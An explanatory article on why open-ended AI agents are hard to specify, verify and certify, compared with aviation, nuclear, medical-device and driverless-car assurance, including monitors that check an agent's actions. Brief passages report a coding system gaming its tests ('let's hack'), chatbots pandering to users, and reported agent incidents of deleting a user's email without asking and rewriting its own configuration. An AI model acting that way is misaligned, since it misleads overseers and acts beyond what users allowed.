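# Why open-ended reasoning systems are hard to predict and verify

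## What is an open-ended reasoning system?

An open-ended reasoning system is a computer system that accepts almost any task and works out how to do it. Nobody can list in advance all the tasks people will give it, the inputs it will receive or the actions it may take. The main examples in 2026 are AI agents, programs that connect a large language model to tools such as a web browser so that it can carry out work over many steps. The same agent may plan a trip and repair a company's software, although its developers wrote no instructions for either task.

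This breadth makes the systems useful, but it also makes their safety hard to establish. Engineers who approve a lift or an aircraft usually list the situations the machine will face and check its behaviour in each. Nobody can finish such a list for an open-ended system, so anyone testing it, proving something about it or approving it for use needs some other kind of evidence.

### Language models, written reasoning and agents

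A language model is a neural network trained to predict text. The network consists of layers of simple calculating units, and each connection between units has a numerical strength called a weight. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey by more than 100 independent experts, describes how developers set these weights. In pre-training, they run billions or trillions of examples through the network over weeks or months, and an algorithm adjusts the weights when the network makes mistakes. In post-training, they reward good answers and penalise bad ones. Programmers do not write down what the model should do with a particular request at any stage, so someone who read every weight would find no instruction for, say, questions about tax.

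Many recent models also produce written reasoning, called a chain of thought, while working towards an answer or action. The survey gives the example of a riddle about something that is dark in the morning light, lives up high until it is ground, and sits dry until it drowns. A system without written reasoning answered "sugar cube" and justified each line. A reasoning system took the lines one at a time, tried a pencil, coffee beans and a candle, and settled on a coffee bean. Neither the user nor the developer had specified those steps.

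An agent is a language model that acts through tools over many steps. Developers add software, known as scaffolding, that gives the model access to a memory, a browser or a whole computer. The user states a goal in ordinary language. The model then plans, acts through a tool, reads the result and plans again. A claim may concern the model or the complete system, and the difference matters here. GPT-5 is a model, while ChatGPT is a system that combines several models with a chat interface, web access and links to other applications. A test of the model alone does not cover those additions.

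### Specification, verification and validation

A specification states what a system must and must not do, precisely enough for someone to check the system against it. Verification is that check. Validation is the separate check that the specification is right for the real use. Engineers' shorthand for verification is "did I build the system right?" and for validation, "did I build the right system?" (Casper, Mindermann, Galeev and colleagues, 2026, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*).

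A lift's specification might require the doors to stay shut unless the car is level with a floor. Engineers verify this requirement by analysing the control program and running the lift. They validate it by asking whether passengers and rescuers want that rule, for instance when a car is stuck between floors during a fire.

With a general-purpose language model, the difficulty starts earlier, because nobody has a full set of such clauses. Developers publish documents on how their models should behave, under names such as "specification" or "constitution", but Casper and colleagues treat the exact boundary between acceptable and unacceptable behaviour as an open research problem. For example, some biology protocols serve both harmless and harmful experiments, and a user can split a harmful task into parts that each look innocent.

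Developers can write a target that is easy to check, but the system may then meet it without doing what they intended. Training a chatbot to produce replies that users approve of can teach it to pander to their opinions. Casper and colleagues also cite a coding system that found weaknesses in how its work was scored, wrote "let's hack" in its reasoning, and passed the tests without solving the problems. Its code would have passed verification against those tests but failed validation, because people wanted code that solved the problems.

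### Four ways of being open

A system can be open in one respect and closed in another. Four respects matter for safety: the inputs it can receive, the actions it can take, the goals people can give it, and the ways it can change after its makers test it.

| System | Inputs | Actions | Goals | Change over time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lift controller | Closed: buttons and a few sensors | Closed: move, stop, open or shut the doors | Closed: the designer fixes them | None until an engineer replaces the program |
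| Chess program | Vast but closed: any position the rules allow | Closed: legal moves | Closed: win the game | Little: new versions between games |
| Driverless car | Open: any scene on the road | Narrow: steer, brake, accelerate, signal | Nearly closed: drive safely to an address | Some: software updates |
| Chatbot | Open: any text | Narrow: text, which affects the world through its readers | Open: any request in words | Some: updates, and the conversation so far |
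| Computer-using agent | Open: any text, plus the web pages, files and messages it meets | Open: whatever a browser or command line allows, including writing new programs | Open: any request in words, plus subgoals the agent forms | Much: updates, stored memory, sometimes edits to its own settings |

A system can face a huge number of possible situations without being open-ended. Nobody could write out every chess position, but a short set of rules defines them all, and a programmer can use those rules to reason about the whole set. No such rules define every street scene a driverless car might meet. The car's makers narrow the problem by stating an operating domain, the conditions in which they intend the car to work safely, such as certain streets, speeds and weather. The car can still meet a scene within that domain that nobody imagined, though its job stays the same and it has few controls.

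Openness is also different from independence or physical power. In *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025) graded real systems from 0 to 5 on autonomy, efficacy (the power to affect the surroundings), goal complexity and generality. They gave a driverless car from Waymo 2 for generality and 4 on the other three scales. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 language model from Anthropic, got 4 for goal complexity and 3 on the other three when it had tools. The grades are their judgements, and later models can do far more, but the comparison still holds. The car acts with less supervision and can kill someone, yet its testers know which job to examine, unlike the testers of Claude.

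Kasirzadeh and Gabriel add that such profiles can change. The same underlying model can rate higher on several scales when someone gives it memory or access to other software, so they recommend reappraising each deployment regularly. A system can also change without a developer's involvement. Sheth, Wehner and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, a paper on the safety of open-ended agents, relay two reported incidents with the open-source agent OpenClaw. In one, a mechanism that condenses the agent's working record dropped the user's instruction to ask before acting, and the agent began deleting the user's email. In the other, an agent scheduled a nightly job that added new instructions to its own configuration file, and people noticed the drift in its behaviour only two weeks later. Both accounts are second-hand, but if they are accurate, each system changed in a way that mattered for safety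 without anyone retraining the model.

### From the toaster to the general system

*The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, written by the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky well before the first large language models, explains how generality changes safety engineering. It begins with ordinary machines. The designers of a nuclear reactor picture specific events that could occur inside it, such as a valve failing, a computer failing or the core heating up, and they build the reactor so that none of these ends in catastrophe. A toaster's designer likewise pictures what could happen with bread and a heating element. The toaster's purpose exists only in the designer's mind. If someone puts a cloth in the slot, it may catch fire, because the toaster is being used in a context its designer never pictured.

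The programmers of Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov, could not have stored a good move for every position. There are too many positions, and the stored moves would have been only as good as the programmers' own chess, which was much weaker than Kasparov's. To build a machine that played better than they did, they had to give up predicting its individual moves. They were still justifiably confident that its moves would tend to steer the game towards positions the rules count as won. Bostrom and Yudkowsky call this criterion non-local because it concerns where a move eventually leads, which an observer cannot tell from the move alone.

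A general system has to act safely across thousands of contexts, including some that no human has yet encountered. Bostrom and Yudkowsky compare this to the way people feed themselves. People do so through millions of different actions, which share a result but fit no compact description. Safe conduct across many fields may be similar, in which case there is "no local specification of good behavior", and an engineer would have to specify conduct by its consequences, roughly as "do things whose results do not harm people". Such a specification can shape the design only if the system, unlike a toaster, forecasts the results of its own actions.

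Since nobody can check the system's behaviour in every context, Bostrom and Yudkowsky conclude that one must instead verify what the system is trying to do. They concede that this would sound strange coming from an aeroplane engineer, who would be promising that a design was very safe without knowing whether the plane would flap its wings or inflate itself with helium. They add that such a promise has value only if it comes from a procedure that would not have passed an unsafe design.

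The middle of this argument has held up well. When a user splits a harmful job into innocent pieces, inspecting any single piece doesn't reveal the harm, as expected of a non-local property. The conclusion is less secure, because partial local descriptions of good behaviour are possible even without a complete one. For example, an operator can forbid an agent to spend money without approval and enforce that rule on each action, whatever the agent is trying to do.

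A more basic problem is that the phrase "trying to do" assumes there is a settled answer for an inspector to find. Casper and colleagues report that scientists still largely don't understand what coherent goals or values, if any, today's leading systems have. They write that current work on alignment (making AI act as its makers intend) therefore deals in practice with behaviour. Bostrom and Yudkowsky may be right that we should verify what a system is trying to do, but nobody yet knows how to inspect that.

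### Predicting details and predicting outcomes

The Deep Blue example separates two kinds of prediction. An observer may try to predict the details of a system's behaviour, meaning the exact moves, words or commands. Or the observer may try to predict a property of the outcome. Let *B* be the set of all courses of action a system might take in some situation, and let *P* be the property that matters, such as "no money leaves the account". Predicting the details means knowing which member of *B* will occur. Predicting the property with certainty means knowing only that

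*P*(*b*) is true for every *b* in *B*.

We can know that a system is safe without knowing exactly what it will do. Nobody knows the exact line a driverless car will take around a parked van, but its makers may still be able to show that it never exceeds a set speed. If every course of action open to a system is safe, unpredictable details do no harm. Predictability doesn't guarantee safety either, since a toaster with a cloth in it can start a fire while heating exactly as its designer intended.

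Yudkowsky's essay *Belief in Intelligence* describes a hypothetical chess game between Kasparov and a lesser grandmaster, Mr. G. A weak player in the audience can guess the next move only by looking for the best one, and so would make the same guess in the same position whichever of the two was to play. Believing that Kasparov is the stronger player changes the spectator's forecast of who will win, but not the guesses about individual moves.

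A commenter quoted in *Seq Rerun Belief in Intelligence*, a later discussion of the essay on the forum LessWrong, replied that a coin has the same feature without being intelligent. Nobody can predict a single toss, but about half of many tosses will predictably be heads. This is a fair objection to treating unpredictable steps as a sign of intelligence. But the share of heads is predictable because many similar tosses average out, whereas we can predict that Kasparov will win because he answers whatever Mr. G does.

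People make both kinds of forecast about AI agents. A success rate from a set of tests is like the forecast for the coin, and it holds as long as new tasks resemble the tested ones. A forecast based on what the agent is steering towards could extend to situations nobody has tested, if there were good reason to believe it.

Deep Blue's programmers had good reason to expect it to win, because chess suits this kind of forecast unusually well. The rules fix every legal move and its effect on the board. They also define a win exactly, and winning was all the programmers wanted from the machine. Nothing off the board counts, and the game comes to an end. Even so, the programmers were forecasting only a tendency to win, and Kasparov won a game in the match he lost. Some theorists have offered proofs that intelligent systems are unpredictable, but a proof that individual moves can't be predicted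 would not rule out this sort of forecast.

An open task lacks most of these advantages. Suppose a company asks an agent to make its website faster. No rules specify which files the agent may change. The company can measure speed, but it can't measure whether the agent has damaged anything else it cares about, and some of the damage may not appear for months. An observer could predict with some confidence that a capable agent will improve the measured speed. But the agent might do so by removing half the pictures, and the company would be unhappy even though the prediction was correct, much as the coding system's passed tests were worthless to the people who had set them.

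In chess the measured result is the wanted result, but in open-ended work the two can differ, and the wanted result may not even be definite. Casper and colleagues point out that people disagree about how AI systems should behave, and that one person's preferences can be incomplete or can shift under influence. To predict outcomes, we need a property to predict, and for many open-ended tasks nobody has stated one that captures what the user wants.

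### The research definition of open-endedness

Some researchers use "open-ended" in a narrower sense that comes from artificial life, the study of lifelike processes in software. In *Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI*, Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman (2020) trace this sense to attempts to reproduce the continual invention of biological evolution. In an early system called Tierra, self-copying programs evolved in a shared computer memory. The experimenter designed only the first program by hand, but parasites evolved, and then parasites of those parasites. Ecoffet and colleagues see a basic tension between creativity and control in such systems, because what eventually emerges is so different from the starting conditions.

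*Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence* (Hughes, Dennis and colleagues, 2024) defines the idea formally. The definition applies to a system that produces a sequence of artifacts, such as designs, proofs or game strategies. The system is open-ended for a given observer exactly when the sequence is both novel and learnable. After seeing the artifacts up to time *t*, the observer uses a statistical model to predict the artifact at a later time *T*. The loss ℓ(*t*, *T*) measures how bad that prediction is, and E denotes the average over chance.

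Novelty: for all *t* and all *T* > *t*, there is a *T*′ > *T* such that E[ℓ(*t*, *T*′)] > E[ℓ(*t*, *T*)].

In words, if the observer stops learning at any moment, then however far ahead one looks, a still less predictable artifact will come later.

Learnability: for all *t* < *t*′ < *T*, E[ℓ(*t*′, *T*)] < E[ℓ(*t*, *T*)].

The condition requires that an observer who has seen more of the history can better predict any given later artifact. Taken literally, this is strict, because every additional artifact must improve the prediction of every later one.

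Hughes and colleagues use a television to show why the definition needs both conditions. A screen of uniform random noise is learnable, because the observer gradually learns the distribution of the noise, but after that it offers nothing new. If someone keeps switching the set to a random channel, each change may be novel, but earlier channels do not help the observer predict the next one. Whether a system is open-ended also depends on the observer. A system that designs aircraft could be open-ended for an aerospace engineering student, but not for a mouse, which could not learn from the designs, or for a vastly more knowledgeable alien, which would not find them new.

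A system can be open-ended in this sense but not in the wider one, and vice versa. Hughes and colleagues say that AlphaGo, the Google DeepMind program that beat the best human players of the board game Go, meets the research definition. During training it kept producing strategies that surprised experts, and people who studied them improved their play. But AlphaGo played only Go, and Kasirzadeh and Gabriel gave it 1 out of 5 for generality.

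Language models, by contrast, take on almost any task in words, but Hughes and colleagues judged in 2024 that they were not open-ended, because developers typically train them on a fixed body of data. An observer who had modelled that data would eventually stop being surprised. Hughes and colleagues acknowledge that this argument has limits. Developers retrain models on new data, and the material in a model's current context can lead it to combine ideas in new ways. A human observer with limited memory may also never stop being surprised.

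Agents that keep memories or revise their own instructions come closer to the research definition. Sheth and colleagues place them on a continuum between static models and fully open-ended systems, which they write are not yet widely deployed. Most agents now in use are therefore open only in the wider sense, in their inputs, actions and goals. A system that met the research definition would become harder to predict by design, and a safety certificate for it would become invalid as its outputs grew less like those the inspectors had seen. An ordinary agent can also face situations that were never tested, even if it invents nothing, because its next user may ask for something the tests did not cover.

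## How do engineers show that other machines are safe?

Engineers usually try to show that a dangerous machine is safe before anyone depends on it, rather than by using it for years and counting the accidents. They state where it will work, find out what could go wrong there, and argue that each problem would be harmless or extremely rare. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, call this assurance. Critical systems often have to fail less than once in a billion uses, and Bloomfield and Rushby hold that testing alone cannot justify confidence in a rate that low. Engineers also need a nearly complete understanding of how the system works.

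Aviation, nuclear power, medicine and road transport all do this work, and each has developed one part of it especially far.

### Aircraft: ranked failures and traceable software

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) asks airliner makers to begin with failure conditions, which are effects on the aircraft, such as losing all braking on landing, regardless of which part caused them. *System Design and Analysis* (2024), the FAA's guidance on complying with its safety rules, limits how often a condition may occur based on its severity.

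| Failure condition | Typical effect | Highest acceptable average probability per flight hour |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slightly more work for the crew, some discomfort | About 1 in 1,000 |
| Major | Much smaller safety margins, possibly injuries | About 1 in 100,000 |
| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injuries to a few people | About 1 in 10 million |
| Catastrophic | Two or more deaths, usually with the loss of the aircraft | About 1 in a billion |

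The figure for catastrophic conditions comes from a simple division. The International Federation of Airworthiness starts from a general goal of less than one accident per 10 million hours for all the aircraft's systems together. If a large aircraft has about 100 failure conditions that could each cause a fatal accident, each condition gets a hundredth of that allowance:

10⁻⁷ ÷ 100 = 10⁻⁹ per flight hour.

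Dividing the allowance makes sense only if someone has listed the conditions. A condition missing from the list gets no share, and nobody has shown that it is rare.

Designers must also assume that any single part can fail on any flight, however reliable it is, and ensure that its failure would not be catastrophic. A catastrophe should therefore require at least two failures. Suppose a valve fails about once in a million flight hours, and its backup has a one-in-a-thousand chance of having already failed unnoticed. The pair meets the target, because 10⁻⁶ × 10⁻³ = 10⁻⁹. The FAA gives figures like these as guidelines and does not let them replace engineering judgement.

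Such probabilities suit parts that wear out or break, but software fails because somebody made a mistake in it, and it may run for years before anything exposes the mistake. The US National Research Council's *Software for Dependable Systems* (2007) explains why testing reveals less about software than about physical things. Physical behaviour is mostly continuous, so engineers who have loaded a beam with five tonnes and with ten can infer how it will behave with seven. A program that works when someone enters 5 or 10 may still crash when they enter 7.

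The FAA accepts that engineers cannot exhaustively test a complex system if they cannot determine all its possible states. Makers must then control how the software is developed, with more rigour where a failure would do more harm. The industry's standard for this, DO-178C, sets 71 objectives for level A software, whose failure could be catastrophic, and 26 for level D software, whose failure would have minor effects. Engineers break the aircraft's requirements down into requirements for each system and then for each piece of software. They must be able to trace every requirement to the code that implements it and the tests that check it, and trace the code back to the requirements. They must remove or justify any code that they cannot trace to a requirement.

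At level A, testers must also show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself. For example, a program might let the engines reverse thrust only if the wheels are carrying weight and the pilot has moved a lever. The testers would change each condition in turn while keeping the other fixed.

Nobody has shown that level A software fails less than once in a billion hours, and no practical amount of testing could, so regulators accept careful development instead. The National Research Council objected that a good process correlates too weakly with good software to count as evidence of dependability, and wanted explicit claims about the finished product. The safety record of airliners suggests that the aviation approach works in practice, but for programs whose developers can explain what each part is for.

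### Nuclear plants: the design basis and what lies beyond it

The designers of a nuclear plant choose a set of accidents that the plant must survive without releasing dangerous amounts of radiation. These design-basis accidents include a large pipe breaking and the loss of outside electricity. The design basis also covers natural events up to a chosen size, such as earthquakes and floods. Designers then calculate how the plant would respond to each event, using deliberately pessimistic assumptions.

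To find out how an accident could come about, analysts draw a fault tree. They put the unwanted event at the top and work down through the combinations of failures that could cause it. Suppose a reactor loses its cooling if two pumps both fail. If each pump fails on one demand in 1,000, and the failures are independent, the chance of losing both is one in a million. But a single flood might disable both pumps. With *p* for the chance that one pump fails by itself and *c* for the chance of a shared cause,

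P(loss of cooling) ≈ *p*² + *c*.

If *c* is only one in 100,000, the total is about 11 in a million, and almost all of it comes from the flood. A second pump helps much less than it first appears to, and a third would hardly help at all.

Nuclear engineers also use defence in depth, which means several layers of protection that should not fail together. The International Atomic Energy Agency describes five layers. Good design and operation prevent faults, control systems correct small departures from normal running, and safety systems handle the design-basis accidents. If those fail, further measures limit the damage to the reactor, and emergency plans protect the people outside.

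At Fukushima Daiichi in Japan, a single event disabled several of these layers. On 11 March 2011 an earthquake cut the plant's outside power. The reactors shut down and the emergency diesel generators started, as designed. Engineers had built the plant's defences for a tsunami of about 6 metres, but the one that arrived less than an hour after the earthquake was about 14 metres high. It flooded generators and electrical equipment, the operators lost the power they needed for cooling, and three reactor cores melted.

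People decide which events the design basis covers, and they can decide wrongly even when they know about a danger. In 2008 staff at TEPCO, the owner of the Fukushima plant, calculated that a tsunami could reach more than 15 metres there, but the company had not raised its defences before the accident. Bloomfield and Rushby also count Fukushima among accidents that grew from unexpected interactions between components, many of which were working correctly, so analysing each pump and generator separately would have missed the problem.

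### Medical devices: approval for a stated use

A medical regulator approves a device for an intended use, which the maker states and supports with evidence that the device is safe and effective for it. For instance, the maker of a program that flags suspected strokes on brain scans has to show that the program finds strokes well enough on scans from the patients it is meant for. The maker does not have to show that the program can find tumours, but cannot sell it for that purpose without new evidence.

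The stated use limits what the maker has to prove, but people may use an approved device in a setting that its maker never studied, where the evidence behind the approval may not apply. The National Research Council gives the example of an intensive care patient connected to a dozen devices from different companies. Each device is designed to keep one thing steady, such as heart rate or breathing, without information about the others. The devices affect one another through the patient's body, so the hospital has accidentally built a larger system that nobody has approved.

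Engineering standards define validation as confirming, with objective evidence, that a system fulfils the requirements for a "specific intended use", although many engineers use the word to mean checking the specification against the real need. *Verification and Validation (V&V)*, a textbook chapter on these standards, points out that software can meet its written requirements and still behave badly in a situation nobody foresaw. Such software has passed verification, and it is hard to call its behaviour a failure of validation because nobody intended the software for that situation. The standards have no word for this case, which is the one that matters most for an open-ended system.

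The idea of intended use is of little help in regulating a general chatbot. In US law, whether a product is a medical device depends largely on what its maker intends it for, and regulators require evidence only for that intended use. A chatbot's maker may not sell it for diagnosis, so regulators may not require evidence that it is safe for that use, even though millions of people can describe their symptoms to it.

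### Road vehicles: the operating domain and unknown scenes

The standard ISO 26262 covers faults in cars, such as a brake failing or a computer crashing. But a driverless car can also cause harm when its camera works and its software runs as written. For example, it may mistake a picture of a person on the back of a bus for a pedestrian and brake hard on a busy road. ISO 21448 covers hazards of this kind, under what engineers call the safety of the intended functionality, or SOTIF.

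The developers begin by stating the car's operating domain, so that the engineers know which conditions to study and which to exclude. The car must also stay within this domain and respond safely if the conditions change around it. Some boundaries are easy to enforce, because a map can keep the car within a city. Others, such as a temporary road closure, depend on the car recognising them.

Within the domain, SOTIF sorts the possible scenarios into a grid.

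| | Known to the developers | Unknown to the developers |
|---|---|---|
| **Safe** | The car handles the scenario, and tests confirm it | The car would cope, but nobody has checked |
| **Unsafe** | The developers must change the car or restrict its domain | Nobody knows that the danger exists |

Developers try to shrink both unsafe areas. They search for unknown dangers by analysing the car's weaknesses, running simulations and driving on real roads. When they find one, they improve the car or narrow the domain, then test again. Because they can't count the unsafe scenarios they haven't found, they can only track how often new ones turn up and argue that the remaining risk is low enough.

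Whether a scenario counts as known depends on how finely people describe it. Every developer of self-driving cars knows about roadworks, but fewer will have tested a closure with a particular arrangement of cones, lorries and police cars, and the car has to respond to the arrangement in front of it. Roads are therefore the nearest comparison for open-ended AI, because no one controls everything that appears on a street, whereas aircraft mostly fly through controlled airspace and nuclear plants stay in one place.

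### What the record of driverless cars shows

Waymo, the leading US robotaxi operator, has now driven enough for its safety record to count as evidence. *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Fortune, 2026) reports the company's analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles up to June 2026. Waymo found that its cars were involved in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers would have been over the same distance. A system can evidently do well on public roads even though its makers never listed every situation it would meet.

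Five months later, on 11 November 2026, California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways after several had entered a construction closure and one had tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo says nobody was hurt and there were no collisions. After the ban, it paused driverless freeway rides across the country for the second time that year. A week later, its cars were still giving more than half a million rides a week on city streets.

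These facts are compatible because the crash figure is an average over all the roads and situations in those miles, while a closed freeway is one rare situation in which the car could behave badly every time. A good average can hide such a weakness, especially if it hasn't hurt anyone yet. California's response also shows the value of an operating domain. The regulator could remove freeways from the service and leave the city streets because the boundary between them was clear.

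This kind of evidence is possible for driving partly because a car has only a few controls. Engineers can write limits for each control and have a simpler program enforce them. An agent with a command line can take too many different actions for engineers to write limits for each one.

A driverless car also has a recognisable fallback, which is to slow down and stop, preferably off the road. A stationary car in a fast lane is a danger, but stopping is usually better than driving on when the software can't interpret its surroundings, and engineers can test whether the car stops properly. An agent can stop too, and little is lost if it is drafting a report. But if it is halfway through moving a company's customer records, stopping may leave them in a worse state than finishing or never starting would.

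Finally, people can measure driving in miles. A mile is a reasonably uniform unit, police and insurers record many crashes, and human drivers provide a comparison. Nobody has an equally good unit for general agents. An agent may correct a spelling mistake in one task and change a hospital's network in the next, so a harm rate per task would mean little without specifying the mix of tasks. Many harms from agents also go unnoticed, which rarely happens with injury crashes.

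### What an open-ended system would need

The methods of all four industries depend on six things: a stated domain, a list of hazards, a specification, a stable design, parts that people can analyse separately, and a way of learning from failures. Open-ended AI systems lack most of these when developers release them. People who want to use these systems in serious work have suggested ways to supply each of the six, and some of the suggestions are good.

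A general agent has no stated domain because its developer offers it for almost anything, but the company that deploys it can choose one. EASA (2026), the European Union's aviation safety agency, suggests that regulators ask what task an AI system will support, where the boundaries of its domain lie and what people should not use it for. A bank could answer these questions about an agent that handles only lost cards. Bloomfield and Rushby go further and examine very small domains, each with its own assurance. Boundaries like these are hard to enforce for a language model. A car can use a map to stay within a city, but a language model has to work out from the words alone whether a request belongs to its job, and someone may word the request to mislead it. The boundaries are also hard to define. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026), by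 researchers at the German Aerospace Center, notes that developers get little guidance on defining these domains even for aircraft, where the tasks are much narrower.

Engineers usually list hazards by taking each of a machine's functions, such as braking, and considering what would happen if it were missing, late or active at the wrong moment. An open-ended agent has no complete list of functions. The FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* (2024) also warns that when analysts study how a learned component might fail, its abnormal behaviour may not even be "identifiable". The best response is to start from the losses people want to prevent, such as stolen money, deleted records or injury, which are far fewer than the ways to cause them. Leveson's System Theoretic Process Analysis, which examines a machine together with its users and organisation, is designed for this.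 Bloomfield and Rushby report that researchers used it on a prescription-monitoring system and a face-recognition system and found previously overlooked hazards in both.

Aviation has a precedent for a hazard list that nobody can complete. The FAA could not define suitable scenarios for testing evacuation slides and emergency lighting against its probability targets, because people may need to evacuate an aircraft for so many reasons. It exempted this equipment from the targets and required particular design features or reliability demonstrations instead. A regulator could treat some AI safeguards similarly, for example by requiring an off switch that works whatever the agent is doing. But the precedent applies much better to such safeguards than to the agent itself, because an evacuation slide has one function however the emergency began.

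Nobody has a full specification for a general-purpose model, and even when the task is narrow, no one can trace a particular weight in a trained network to a requirement. The FAA explains that in ordinary engineering, designers derive the requirements for each part from the requirements for the whole. Training breaks this link because it may produce a network with thousands of weights doing simple arithmetic, and today's language models have billions of weights.

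Those who think engineers can still supply a specification usually argue for a partial one. The National Research Council pointed out that no system is dependable in every respect, so engineers should state the few properties that matter most and the conditions under which they hold. *Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System* gives example requirements, at aviation's highest level of rigour, for a neural network that helps line an aircraft up with a runway. The network can remain a black box if the requirements concern its inputs and outputs. This approach is persuasive for runway alignment, where geometry determines the right answer and instruments can measure it, and for a few firm rules about an agent, such as a spending limit. It is much less useful for the rest of the agent's work, where people often can't say in advance what a correct result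 would look like.

A stable design is easier to provide. The FAA distinguishes "learned" AI, which stays fixed in use, from "learning" AI, which keeps changing. Engineers can assess a fixed version, then assess each update before releasing it. The FAA's *Technical Discipline* page on machine learning warns that the safety of continually changing systems "cannot rely on traditional aviation design assurance". US medical law allows a middle option, in which a maker gets advance approval for a plan of specified changes and the tests that each must pass.

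Most language models have fixed weights between updates, so they would count as learned rather than learning systems. But an agent's memory and instructions can still change, as they reportedly did in the OpenClaw incidents, which limits how much fixed weights help in showing that the agent is safe. An operator can freeze the memory and instructions too, but users often want an agent that remembers and adapts.

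Fault trees and software tracing require parts that people can examine one at a time, and a neural network doesn't divide up this way. Even a standard software test loses its value, because almost every input runs through the whole network. A tester can exercise all the code with one example and learn hardly anything about the next. Bloomfield and Rushby therefore propose treating the network as a single untrusted part and surrounding it with simpler systems that check its actions and can overrule it. Engineers have long done something similar with bought-in software of uncertain quality. The argument that the whole system is safe then depends mostly on the checks.

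Bloomfield and Rushby acknowledge the main obstacle, which is that a guard that stops a car from hitting other vehicles has to detect them, and this usually requires machine learning too. The problem is worse for language. A simple program can block payments above a certain amount, but a guard that decides whether an email is deceptive has to interpret the email. That guard will probably be another language model, perhaps trained on much the same text, so it may make the same mistakes as the agent. In the pump example, that possibility belongs in *c*, the shared cause, and nobody has a reliable estimate of it.

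Learning from failures is the condition that AI systems come closest to meeting. Operators can record everything an agent reads and does, and a correction can reach every copy at once, which is impossible with human drivers. The FAA expects data from aircraft in service to reveal problems quickly. When an aircraft part cracks, engineers can often find the cause, replace that part across the fleet and explain why the crack won't recur. But developers who retrain a language model to stop one kind of mistake cannot be sure that they have removed the cause, and they may have changed the model's behaviour in other situations. They have to test the model again, and the earlier evidence only partly applies.

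### How regulators treat learned and generative AI

Regulators have begun without a complete solution, mostly with small, well-defined uses. The FAA expects its existing rules for aircraft systems to be adequate for learned components, because those rules require a result without prescribing a method. But it considers the existing detailed guidance on software "not adequate" for these components, so it works out what evidence is needed for each project. It wants companies to gain experience first with experimental aircraft, small drones and functions whose failure would do little harm.

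Machine learning has already contributed to ACAS X, an important safety system that helps airliners avoid collisions. The FAA notes that designers wrote the logic of its predecessor around particular scenarios, while the standards for ACAS X use risk models developed with machine learning. ACAS X is a poor precedent for an assistant that answers any question a pilot might ask, because its task is narrow.

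A common standard for machine learning in aircraft systems has been slow to arrive. The industry bodies SAE International and EUROCAE formed a joint committee on AI in 2019. By 2025, according to their presentation to the FAA, *ARP6983 / ED-324*, the committee had published a statement of concerns and a set of definitions, but not yet the standard for developing such systems. *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026), the report of a three-year US research project, also concluded that assurance and certification still needed significant advances. Some people in the industry are less worried about the lack of general rules. At a business aviation meeting described in Autonomy Global's *Certifying the Future*, speakers favoured building up from concrete examples over trying to regulate every possibility at the start. That approach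 suits a system that stops an aircraft when something blocks the taxiway, but it suits an open-ended system less well because regulators can learn little from a concrete example about the other things people will ask of the system.

European regulators have written more general rules, also in stages. EASA divides AI into four levels, from automated handling of information at level 0 to advanced automation with little or no human intervention at level 3. In November 2025 it proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation. Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation* describes these as a first step that covers systems that learn from labelled or unlabelled data and leaves generative AI for a later extension. In June 2026 EASA released draft guidance that also covered level 3 systems, reinforcement learning (training by reward) and symbolic AI (which works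 with explicit rules). By September, the agency was moving towards separate requirements for each area of aviation, according to *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026).

Language models are still mainly a subject for discussion in this work. EASA listed them among the emerging technologies for its September 2026 conference, and at another EASA event the airline group Lufthansa described its study of a language-model assistant for troubleshooting. Such an assistant might enter service without anyone proving much about the model, because EASA holds that a tool may need no approval of its own if people fully and independently verify its output. An engineer who uses the assistant to find a likely fault and then confirms it by inspecting the aircraft is not relying on the model for safety. This works as long as the engineer actually does the inspection and the inspection would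 reveal the model's mistakes.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has authorised more than a thousand medical devices that use AI, many of them for reading scans. Generative products fit its approach less easily, because one chatbot can discuss a headache, a drug dose and a patient's despair in the same conversation. In draft guidance published in January 2025, the agency asked makers of AI devices to plan for the product's whole life, including how they will monitor its performance after sale. In November 2025, its digital health advisers met to consider generative devices for mental health, none of which the FDA had authorised by then.

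In January 2026 the FDA also relaxed its guidance on software that supports doctors' decisions. Some programs that give a doctor a single recommendation can now reach the market without review as medical devices, provided the doctor can independently examine the basis for the recommendation. With those programs, the doctor takes over a check that the regulator would otherwise have made and has to repeat it for each patient.

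## How much testing would be enough?

Developers of language models rely heavily on tests, but simple arithmetic shows why Bloomfield and Rushby doubt that tests alone can establish a very low failure rate. Suppose that testers draw cases at random from the same mix that users will bring, and that they recognise every failure. This is the most favourable situation for testers, since real tests rarely resemble use that closely, and the only remaining question is how many cases they need.

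### What a clean result shows

If a system fails on a share *p* of cases, and the cases are independent, the probability that it passes *n* tests in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. A cautious tester looks for the largest *p* that would still produce such a clean run 5% of the time:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05.

Taking natural logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is almost exactly −*p*, so

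*p* ≈ 3/*n*.

Under what statisticians call the rule of three, a tester who sees no failures in *n* independent tests can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3/*n*. To meet regulatory requirements, drug researchers use the rule to set an upper limit on the estimated risk of a side effect that no patient in a trial suffered. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, a review of drug-safety methods, warns that the result can make an unobserved side effect look more common than it is. The true rate may be far below the limit, or even zero.

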